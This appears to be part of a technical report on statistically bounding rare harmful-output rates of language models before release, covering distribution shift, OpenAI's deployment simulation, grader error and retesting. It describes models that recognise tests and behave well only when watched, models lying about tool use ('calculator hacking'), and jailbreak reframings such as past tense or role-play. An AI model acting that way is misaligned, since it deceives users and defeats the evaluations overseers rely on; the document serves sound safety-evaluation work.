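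These figures depend on the assumed bell curve, and a method's errors may have a longer tail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires fewer assumptions. Suppose a developer can show that at least 90% of a method's past estimates were no more than 100 times too low. An estimate of one in a million then supports 90% confidence that the rate is at most one in 10,000. As in the earlier table of priors, about 830 clean responses are enough for 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

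The 90% figure has to come from cases in which someone later learned the true rate. Those cases mostly involve behaviours common enough to count, and their models and prompts may differ from the ones at issue. Schwarzer and Niekum's results show how much the errors can change with the prompts. A developer could build a more relevant record by estimating the rates of several milder harms before each release and comparing them with the rates users later encounter.

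## Test prompts and the prompts of real use

Before release, a developer has to choose test prompts without knowing what users will ask. A food inspector can sample any item in the batch, because the whole batch is already in the warehouse.

### Drawing from a batch that exists

An inspector who samples at random doesn't need to know where the contamination is. If 2% of the items are contaminated and every item is equally likely to be drawn, each draw has a 2% chance of finding contamination, whether the bad items are in one corner or spread throughout the batch. Dahms therefore includes independent random draws in the definition of a sampling plan. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the collected rules of US federal agencies, warns that haphazard selection generally can't ensure that every unit has an equal chance of being chosen. *Sampling Plans* (2007), a food-hygiene teaching text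 from Freie Universität Berlin, says that only unrestricted random sampling guarantees a valid estimate.

Grain inspectors can't number every kernel in a barge to draw a simple random sample, so they take portions at equal intervals from a random starting point. *Sampling*, a guide from the US Department of Agriculture, reports a simulation of this method on a lot with ten equal layers, five with no damaged kernels and five with 2% damaged. With ten or more portions, the sample included every layer, and the binomial formula described the spread of the estimates well. With fewer portions, the estimates varied more than the formula implied, but they were still right on average because the random start gave every layer the same chance of being sampled.

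A developer's batch consists of future responses, and a sample taken before release cannot include most of their prompts because nobody has written them yet. The developer can sample at random from a public test set or from last month's conversations, but that supports conclusions only about that test set or that month.

### Linking the test to real use

Test prompts come from one distribution, Q, and prompts in deployment come from another, P. Kaur points out that a clean test on Q, one that finds no harmful output, puts no limit on the rate of harmful output under P unless the developer assumes some link between the two. Suppose a model always responds harmfully to one group of prompts and never to others. If that group makes up one in a million prompts in Q but 99% of those in P, a test with 3,000 prompts will almost certainly be clean, yet the model will respond harmfully to 99% of prompts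 in deployment. Larger tests don't solve the problem, because the group could be even rarer in Q or missing from it.

The two distributions differ in practice. Kaur compared the wording of two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with that of 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On one measure of similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other and only 0.057 against the real queries. This is unsurprising, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. The test prompts may still resemble the requests of real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests that could be used to check.

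One useful link is a limit on how much more common any kind of prompt can be in use than in the test. Divide prompts into classes, and let r(i) be the harmful-output rate in class i, assumed to be the same in the test and in use. Then:

rate in use = Σ P(i) r(i) = Σ [P(i)/Q(i)] × Q(i) r(i) ≤ M × Σ Q(i) r(i) = M × rate in the test

Here M is the largest value of P(i)/Q(i) across all classes. Bishop's *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto* gives this rule for systems that shut down nuclear plants in an emergency. Engineers can list the incidents that would call on such a system and estimate how often each occurs. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) works out the bound that testers can claim when the mix of demands in operation differs from the mix in the test.

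After 3,000 clean responses, a developer with a uniform prior is 95% sure that the rate of harmful output on test prompts is below one in 1,000. If no class of prompts is more than five times as common in use as in the test, the developer can be equally sure that the rate in use is below five in 1,000. Lowering that bound to one in 1,000 takes about 15,000 clean responses. The fivefold adjustment is pessimistic because it covers the case where all the harm comes from the class whose share grew most.

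Bishop notes that adding tests of rare demands makes the result less sensitive to such changes. Suppose chemistry questions make up 0.1% of both the test and current use. If their share of use rises to 1%, M is 10. If they had made up 10% of the test, M would be only 1.1 after the same rise, because the other prompts would be 99% of use and 90% of the test.

The rule has two weaknesses. A class missing from the test makes M infinite, and r(i) may differ between the test and real use, since students and poisoners both ask chemistry questions but word them differently. Narrower classes make a constant r(i) more plausible, but their shares of future use are harder to predict.

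For conventional software, Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, related test results to real use in a different way, through the change in how often each segment of the program runs. In some cases this gives a maximum failure rate that holds for any pattern of use. A language model performs much the same calculations for every prompt, so counting them would reveal little about which prompts are dangerous.

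### A small hostile share

Suppose ordinary users get one harmful response per million prompts. Another 0.1% of prompts come from people who are trying to get harmful output and succeed 5% of the time. The overall rate is:

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.000051

The overall rate is 51 harmful responses per million prompts, and 50 of the 51 come from hostile prompts. Even a perfect test would give a rate 51 times too low if it used only ordinary prompts, and almost 1,000 times too high if it used only hostile ones. A random sample of 3,000 prompts from the whole mixture would contain only about three hostile ones and would have an 86% chance of producing no harmful responses.

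Testing the two groups separately and weighting the results requires far fewer prompts. With 300 hostile prompts, the developer would expect about 15 harmful responses, which puts the rate of harmful responses to hostile prompts between roughly 3% and 8%. If 0.1% of all prompts are known to be hostile, the overall rate is between about 30 and 80 in a million. A random sample from the whole mixture would need about 300,000 prompts to produce 15 harmful responses.

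The ordinary rate has little effect on the total here. Multiplying it by ten would raise the total only from 51 to 60 in a million, whereas doubling the hostile share would raise it to 101. The hostile share is also the figure a developer is least likely to know before release. If it is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, its average is 0.37%, and the expected overall rate is 186 in a million. Testing more responses wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, because it is about the users rather than the model.

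### Replaying real conversations

A developer with a model already in use can borrow its users' prompts. In June 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix).
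2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count each known kind with an automated grader, and use its rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare.

The study covered four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The graders looked for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of unacceptable content, such as hate, and the other nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The sample excluded business customers, programmers using the models through OpenAI's API, temporary chats, chats with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. People with something to hide may be more likely to fall into some of these groups.

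Williams and colleagues tested their method mainly on GPT-5.4. They registered forecasts before its release, then improved the method after release and registered new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The table gives five of the 20 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
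| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The same graders produced the forecasts and the observed rates, so a grader that missed half of all cases could still show close agreement.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, which covers nine of the content categories and consists of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Over three changes of model, 13 of the rates in those categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the existing test predicted seven (54%). Three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremism, where it had found no cases in any model and so predicted no change.

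This comparison covers only rates that changed a lot, and a developer can't know in advance which ones will. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right on 20 and the older test on 16.

The simulation did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and a statistical test found no sign of an advantage (p = 0.66). It was closer in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. When little changes, an imperfect forecast will often be less accurate than assuming no change. But a developer who always assumes no change will never get a warning that a new model is worse, so the simulation is still more useful for a release decision.

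### Errors that a larger sample would not fix

Calculator hacking means using a web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search. The simulation forecast a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

Chance can't explain this error. The previous model supplied about 200,000 conversations, so the forecast corresponds to about three cases. With the Jeffreys prior, three cases in 200,000 give a 95% upper bound of 3.5 per 100,000, a tenth of the rate users then encountered. The beta posterior was far too narrow because it accounted only for sampling error, not for differences between the simulation and real use.

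A developer could widen the posterior using the method's past errors. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an error of 21-fold or more would occur less than once in a million forecasts, but it occurred at least once in 60 forecasts. A release rule should therefore use the actual errors, including the worst, rather than a bell curve fitted to the typical ones.

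Williams and colleagues traced the errors by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of prefixes, one from conversations with the previous model and one from GPT-5.4's own conversations after release. The difference between these two simulations shows the effect of using the wrong prompts. The second simulation and GPT-5.4's real replies have the same model and source of prompts, so the difference between them shows the effect of an unrealistic test environment.

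The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without that problem, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves users, and they have since corrected it. The 2.5-fold figure is encouraging, but it comes from successive models in one product and from behaviours common enough to count, so the error could be larger for rarer harms or a very different model.

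OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service with ten million prompts a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 50 times daily. A catastrophic failure with a rate of one in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI therefore treats the method as an addition to adversarial testing and says that work aimed specifically at rare catastrophes is still necessary.

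The lowest rate that can be detected is higher when searching for new kinds of misbehaviour. The search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, and it found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind of misaligned behaviour was more common than about one in 35,000. This assumes that the search catches every kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and the evidence for that assumption comes from only one behaviour, which was fairly common.

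### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used. Its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when people got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 behaviours in the new replies with the rates in real use.

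The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. If a WildChat test gives a rate of one in 10,000 and its error is similar to the earlier ones, the true rate is probably between one in 110,000 and one in 900. That range may be narrow enough for judging rates of insults, but it is too wide for a rule with a limit of one in 1,000. In Williams and colleagues' comparison on three models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent conversations. Tests with WildChat prompts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

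An outside evaluator usually can't see a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the dishonesty categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for one of them, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled.

WildChat did worst on behaviours connected with tools and long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for six such categories than for the others. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6 for eight categories that include these six, unless they averaged the errors in different ways. The direction of the difference is therefore more reliable than its size.

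Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking by Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings put them in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or that Petri's scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults. If the second explanation is right, neither ranking provides much evidence about rare catastrophes. The researchers could not check how often the other companies' models misbehave in real use, because those companies' conversations are private.

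### Models that recognise a test

Even perfectly chosen prompts can give misleading results if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 recognized tests in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how someone might be checking or scoring it.

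| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | States that it is being tested | Reasons about checks or scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 0–26.8% | 0.8–76% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |

The model could identify almost every traditional test, often from obvious signs such as an exam-style question. The first column shows what it could work out when asked, and the other two show that it mentioned being tested much less often on its own. Automated monitors judged that thoughts about being tested had affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in real use, mainly because such thoughts were more common in those tests.

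The similar figures for simulation and real use are reassuring, but they don't prove that a model can't tell simulated conversations from real ones. The separate copy judged whether each conversation looked like a test and did not compare the two kinds. A model might notice, for example, that the earlier replies in a prefix are not in its own style.

Suppose a model is always harmless when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of 3,000 test prompts, only about 30 of its clean responses are informative about prompts it doesn't recognise as tests. With a uniform prior, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful output for those prompts is then about 9%, instead of 0.1% if all 3,000 responses were informative. If it recognises 5%, as in the simulation, about 2,850 responses are informative and the bound hardly changes. The assumption of harmlessness is a worst case, because a model that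 could identify a test if asked may not consider whether it is being tested, or may behave the same anyway.

Clean results can't rule out a model that behaves well only in tests. Suppose a developer assigns a 2% probability to such a model, with a harmful-output rate of 1% in real use. The developer splits the remaining 98% equally between a model with a rate of one in 100,000 and a model with a rate of one in 1,000, each with the same rate in tests and in use. After 3,000 clean responses, the probability of the one-in-1,000 model falls from 49% to 5%, but the probability of the model that behaves well only in tests rises from 2% to almost 4%. That model then accounts for nearly nine tenths of the expected harm. Further clean responses to recognisable tests would make it even more probable, as with Salako and Zhao's perfectly correlated tests.

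Evidence from skilled attackers is also weaker if the model recognises that it is being tested. Kaur's hypothetical campaign has a success rate of 90% on risky models and 10% on acceptable ones, so when it provoked no harm, the odds that the model was risky fell ninefold. If a risky model recognises the campaign half the time and then behaves well, the success rate on risky models drops to 45%, and the odds fall by a factor of only 1.6. Kaur warns that a success rate measured on a reference model would then overstate the strength of the evidence from a clean result.

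The developer therefore needs evidence about whether the candidate recognizes the release gate's prompts as tests, such as rates like those in the table. The model's written reasoning can provide this evidence only while it reflects how the model reaches its decisions. Williams and colleagues caution that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

### Agents and their tools

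Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent that edits files, searches the web and runs programs. One task can involve hundreds of such actions, and the files and websites may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4. At first, when another model compared real and simulated runs, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

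That result shows only that one model could not spot the difference. The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself and got rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. Because the model and the tasks stayed the same, this tests the simulated tools, but not whether people give a new and more capable agent different tasks. The researchers used only tasks for which they had the complete code, and employees of an AI company are not typical users.

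### Attackers who adapt

Replayed conversations come from people who were using the previous model. Attackers among them chose prompts that might work on that model and probably dropped those that did not. After a release, attackers try prompts on the new model, keep the ones that work and share them.

In the earlier mixture, hostile prompts succeeded 5% of the time and the overall rate was 51 in a million. If attackers find and share a prompt that works half the time, and all of them switch to it, the rate rises to about 500 in a million, even though the model and the hostile share are unchanged. If news of the prompt also triples the number of attackers, the rate reaches about 1,500 in a million. The ratio rule gives no protection, because a prompt that nobody had thought of before the release has no share in the test, so M is infinite. Extreme-value forecasts don't help either, because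 they rely on future prompts coming from the test's distribution.

A developer can imitate attackers by letting testers adapt their prompts too. Kaur also recommends measuring how much worse a model does against families of attack that its developers have not prepared for. A model that refuses a request may comply when the same request is put in the past tense, in another language, in code or in a role-play. If attacks the developers prepared for succeed 1% of the time and others succeed 10% of the time, the developer should use a rate closer to 10% for the hostile share of prompts, because attackers will favour whatever works. Even that rate may be too low, because the test can include only attacks that someone already knows about.

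### Changes after the test

The conditions of use can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues list new applications, new tools, world events, changes in privacy rules and seasonal patterns as examples. They warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

The conditions are already unstable. In their weekly figures, the rate of misbehaviour for a typical category varied more within the life of one model than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They took prefixes from the whole period of the previous model's use, and later concluded that prefixes from the most recent conversations might have been better.

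Food inspectors also have to allow for what happens after the test, because bacteria can multiply between the factory and the plate. The International Commission on Microbiological Specifications for Foods sets the number of samples partly by how people will handle the food. Dahms reports that a serious hazard requires 5 clean samples if later handling reduces the danger, 10 if handling doesn't change the danger and 20 if handling may increase it. For a severe hazard, the numbers are 15, 30 and 60. Under Dahms' assumptions, 5 samples give a 95% chance of rejecting a batch with a typical concentration of one bacterium per 32 grams. With 20 samples, the chance is the same at one bacterium per 185 grams, so bacteria at that concentration could multiply roughly sixfold before reaching one per 32 grams.

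A developer can do the same for changes with a limited effect. If a change in use could at most quadruple the harmful-output rate, the developer needs about four times as many clean responses to support the original limit. For a new system prompt, the developer may be able to argue that the model is probably no worse than before. But in Zhao and colleagues' driving example, a company that was 99% sure of this still had to repeat more than a quarter of the test.

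A new tool can make new harms possible. A model that can only write text can draft a fraudulent email, but one with access to an email account can also send it to thousands of people. Multiplying the harm rate from the old test cannot account for harms that could not have occurred in that test. The release gate should therefore list the tools and settings it covers, and the developer should test any new tool before users can access it.

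## Mistakes in recognising a harmful output

In large tests, developers usually use another language model to count the harmful responses. This grader will flag some harmless responses and miss some harmful ones. When harm is rare, the false alarms distort the count more than the misses do, because nearly all the responses are harmless.

### Flags per million responses

A grader's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags a harmful response. Its specificity is the probability that it doesn't flag a harmless one, and one minus the specificity is the false-positive rate, f. If p is the true harmful-output rate, then:

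flag rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose that one response in 100,000 is harmful, and that a grader flags 90% of harmful responses and 0.1% of harmless ones. A million responses include ten harmful ones, and the grader flags nine of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless responses. The flag rate is about 100 times the true rate, and fewer than 1% of the flags are correct.

With this grader, a gate that allows no flags in 3,000 responses would reject a harmless model 95% of the time. False flags make up a smaller share of all flags as harm becomes more common. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. In the paper's calculation, about half of all flags are false when the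 prevalence and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%.

Missed harms have a more limited effect. A grader that misses a third of them lowers the count by a third, however rare the harm is. If the grader raises no false alarms, a developer can make up for the misses by requiring about 4,500 clean responses instead of 3,000.

### Subtracting the false alarms

Solving the formula for p gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978:

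p = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, the correction gives (0.00100899 − 0.001) / 0.899, which is exactly one in 100,000. But in a test of a million responses, the number of flags varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 32, and only about nine flags are true. Nearly four in ten such tests will produce fewer than 1,000 flags, and the formula will then return a negative rate. When p is far below f, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and chance variation can exceed the difference between them. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the true rate would take about 200 million responses, compared with 1.6 million for a perfect grader.

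The developer also has to estimate s and f, usually from a calibration set of responses that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate. With F for the flag rate, n for the number of graded responses, and m₀ and m₁ for the numbers of harmless and harmful responses in the calibration set, it is:

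variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Grading more responses reduces only the first term. People would have to label another 200 million harmless responses to bring the second term's standard error down to a quarter of the true rate. By this formula, a developer with a fixed budget for human labels should have people label a random sample directly, unless the true rate is above about 0.14%. Model graders can also be too inaccurate to help even when the outcome is common. Lee and colleagues tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. None gave more precise estimates than the same number of human labels used directly, though one did on an easier benchmark.

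The denominator contains s − f, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one and is called Youden's J. The variance grows as 1/J², so a grader with a J of 0.1 gives a variance about 80 times that of one with a J of 0.9, all else being equal.

### Reviewing the flagged responses

A remedy that takes less work is to have someone check the flagged responses, which in the example means reading about 1,000 responses instead of a million. The table compares three second reviewers.

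| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the grader | 9 | about 1,000 |
| Confirmed by a perfect reviewer | 9 | 0 |
| Confirmed by a reviewer who accepts 95% of true flags and 1% of false ones | 8.6 | 10 |
| Flagged again by the same grader, with a correlation of 0.7 | 8.7 | about 700 |

Even a reviewer who rejects 99% of false flags leaves slightly more false cases than true ones. The last row describes a developer who runs the grader again. If the grader's two verdicts on the same response have correlation ρ, the grader repeats a false flag with probability f + ρ(1 − f), which is close to ρ when f is small.

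Such correlations can be high. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge, ten times per answer, whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. On the main set of questions, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Harm grading may differ, but a developer should assume that repeated verdicts share most of their mistakes until a test shows otherwise.

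Reviewers who check only flagged responses can't find the tenth harmful one, because the grader never flagged it. Dividing the nine confirmed cases by the grader's sensitivity of 90% corrects the total, but the developer has to know that sensitivity. A random check of 10,000 unflagged responses would have only a 1% chance of including the missed one, so developers usually measure sensitivity on harmful responses that they have collected or provoked. If the grader misses a kind of harm that is absent from this collection, the measured sensitivity will be too high.

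### Error rates in recent studies

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used a group of language models to grade responses to jailbreaks. They calibrated the group on 859 responses with human labels. The group they chose missed 16.4% of the harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. In the benchmark, it flagged 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks. The correction gives a harmful rate of (0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379), or −42%.

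A grader with a false-positive rate of 37.9% should flag at least that share of responses, even if all of them are harmless. So its false-positive rate on the benchmark must have been much lower than on the calibration set, which came from only 15 original prompts. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, but they consider the grader stable enough to rank systems against a common reference.

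That ranking requires similar error rates on every system's responses, which isn't guaranteed. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one model grade two others' answers to exam questions. The grader's J was similar for the two models in maths (0.64 and 0.67) but not in biology (0.18 and 0.53). Fiedler found that reusing one model's calibration for both could produce a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. OpenAI's deployment simulation applies the same graders to different models, so it faces a similar risk.

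In the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), three automated evaluators together had a false-positive rate of 2.3% on 600 human-labelled jailbreak attempts, but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. They missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. The labellers were experienced in red-teaming but were not subject experts. They later rechecked every case where they and the evaluators had disagreed, but this recheck could not reveal mistakes that both had made.

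A grader can agree with people or with a better grader on most responses and still have very low sensitivity. If a fifth of responses are harmful, a grader that never flags anything is right 80% of the time. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) tested graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which often labelled harmful compliance as evasion. One of these graders could agree with a leading model on nearly four fifths of responses while understating the success of jailbreaks more than twentyfold.

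These results make it risky to carry error rates over from an earlier model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends checking a random sample of the new system's own output, with known selection probabilities. Where the calibration data don't cover that output, it recommends reporting a set of possible values instead of a single corrected figure. For rare harms, however, a modest random sample may contain no harmful responses, in which case it can be used to estimate the false-positive rate but not the sensitivity.

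### Including the grader in the posterior

In a Bayesian analysis, the developer puts priors on s, f and p, then updates all three using the human labels and the flags. Estimates of p can't be negative, because its prior excludes negative values. *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (2024), an early example, used beta distributions for graders' accuracy when estimating how often people would prefer one model's text to another's.

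Suppose a grader flags 150 of 100,000 responses. People have also checked its verdicts on 10,000 harmless responses and found ten false flags. The table assumes a known sensitivity of 90% and uniform priors for the other rates.

| Evidence about false positives | Responses graded | 95% interval for harmful responses per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate known to be exactly 0.1% | 100,000 | 31 to 85 |
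| 100 false flags in 100,000 harmless responses | 100,000 | 21 to 90 |
| 10 false flags in 10,000 harmless responses | 100,000 | 5 to 115 |
| 10 false flags in 10,000 harmless responses | unlimited, same flag rate | 5 to 107 |

In the third row, most of the uncertainty is about the grader. Grading an unlimited number of responses would barely narrow the interval, but ten times as many human labels would narrow it by more than a third.

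This uncertainty can also change the release decision. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert a limit on the failure rate into a limit on the flag rate, then lower it to allow for chance and for errors in the estimates of s and f. With a harm limit of one in 1,000, a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a model at that limit, and 100,000 graded responses, a model passes with up to about 167 flags if the developer knows that s is 90% and f is 0.1%. If the developer estimated the same values from 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless responses, the maximum is about 133. A model with a harm rate of half the limit would average about 145 flags, so it would usually pass in the first case and fail in the second.

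Repeated verdicts can replace the human labels only if the analysis accounts for the correlation between verdicts. Zhang and Martinez first estimated the graders' error rates from repeated verdicts alone, treating the verdicts as independent. The 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the true value in all 42 settings. A beta-binomial model, like the one for repeated prompts, made the intervals about twelve times wider on the main set of questions, and about 90% of them then contained the true value.

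Other estimators can be more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) showed this for two of them when the grader's verdicts are yes or no. One starts with the share of harmful responses in a human-labelled sample, then adjusts it using the grader's verdicts on a much larger sample. But at a true rate of one in 100,000, a human-labelled sample of 10,000 will contain no harmful responses about nine times out of ten, so this method will usually start from a share of zero.

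### How food models treat detection

A laboratory test for bacteria has no single sensitivity, because it is more likely to detect a heavily contaminated item. In a model of Listeria contamination in frozen vegetables, Gonzales-Barron, Pouillot and colleagues (2024) therefore define sensitivity for each bacterium. If a pack of U grams contains N bacteria and the laboratory tests g grams, the probability of a positive result is:

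P(positive) = 1 − (1 − s × g/U)ᴺ

With a 500-gram pack, a 25-gram sample and s = 0.9, each bacterium has a 4.5% chance of being in the sample and being detected. The test therefore detects contamination 4.5% of the time in a pack with one bacterium, 37% with ten and 99% with 100. The packs it misses are mostly those with the fewest bacteria. A developer can't assume that a grader mostly misses the least harmful outputs, since an expert-level answer about a pathogen may be both more dangerous and harder to recognise than a crude threat.

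The vegetable model can also count the bacteria in positive samples. It then rejects the lot if more than c samples are positive or if any count exceeds M, a higher limit. *A Quantitative Risk Assessment Model for Listeria monocytogenes in Ready-to-Eat Cantaloupe* (Guillier, Gonzales-Barron and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar choice of plans.

Counts are informative even when every item is below the limit. Suppose five carcasses from a chicken flock are all below a limit of 1,000 bacteria per gram. If their typical count is about 300, the spread within flocks in the Swedish Campylobacter model implies that roughly 25% of the flock is over the limit. If their typical count is about 10, the model implies that 0.3% is. With yes-or-no labels, both cases would appear as the same five passes.

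### Severity scores for AI outputs

A severity score might similarly make near misses informative. Maple and colleagues' graders give each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it helps someone carry it out. In most categories, a response counts as harmful if either score is 2. Two models with no harmful responses may therefore differ if one always scores 0 and the other often scores 1.

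But a score of 1 for help means the output contains only background or widely known information. A flock with many counts of 900 probably includes some of 1,100, since the same process contaminated all the birds. A model that often gives general chemistry information, however, may never give a recipe for a weapon, because its training may have taught it to stop at that point. The scores also have no unit, so a 2 isn't twice as harmful as a 1.

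People also agree less about how harmful a response is than about whether it is harmful. When nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses, their reliability was 0.88 for the harmful-or-harmless label, but 0.54 for the acceptability scale and 0.63 for the help scale.

In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) use simulated data to demonstrate a Bayesian model that analyses such scores without assuming equal steps between them. The model places each response on a continuous hidden scale and estimates the cutpoints between adjacent scores, along with how strict each grader is. If none of a candidate's responses scores 2, its results can't show how far its 1s are from the cutpoint between 1 and 2. The developer could estimate that distance from earlier models that produced 2s, but would have to assume that the new model's responses are spread along the scale in the same way.

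## Retesting, choosing among candidates and checks after release

A model with a harmful-output rate of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of answering 1,000 independent prompts without a harmful response. If its developer runs five such tests and releases the model after any clean one, the model has a 90% chance of release, because the chance that all five tests find a harmful response is 0.63⁵, or 10%. An outsider who hears only about the clean test would think the release rule was stricter than it was.

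### Counting the failed runs

Repeated testing is not a problem if the developer counts every test. Suppose the first four tests contained five harmful responses in total and the fifth, with 1,000 responses, contained none. With a uniform prior, the fifth test alone gives a 63% probability that the rate of harmful responses is below one in 1,000, but all 5,000 responses together give only 38%.

If a reviewer knows that the developer allowed itself five attempts but hasn't seen the failed results, the reviewer has to use the probability that at least one of five tests would be clean. A single test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of being clean if the rate of harmful output is one in 10,000, and a 37% chance if it is one in 1,000, so a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 2.5. The chance of at least one clean test in five is almost 100% at the lower rate and 90%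 at the higher one, so that result multiplies the odds by only 1.1. A reviewer who doesn't know how many attempts there were can't calculate the factor. Developers can prevent this problem by registering each test before they run it.

### Stopping early

A developer who counts every response may stop testing at any time without spoiling the posterior. If the decision to stop depends only on the results so far, the probability of getting k harmful responses in n and then stopping is:

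pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × P(stop | results so far)

The second factor doesn't contain p, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. A run of 3,000 clean responses gives the same posterior whether the developer planned 3,000 or planned 10,000 and stopped early.

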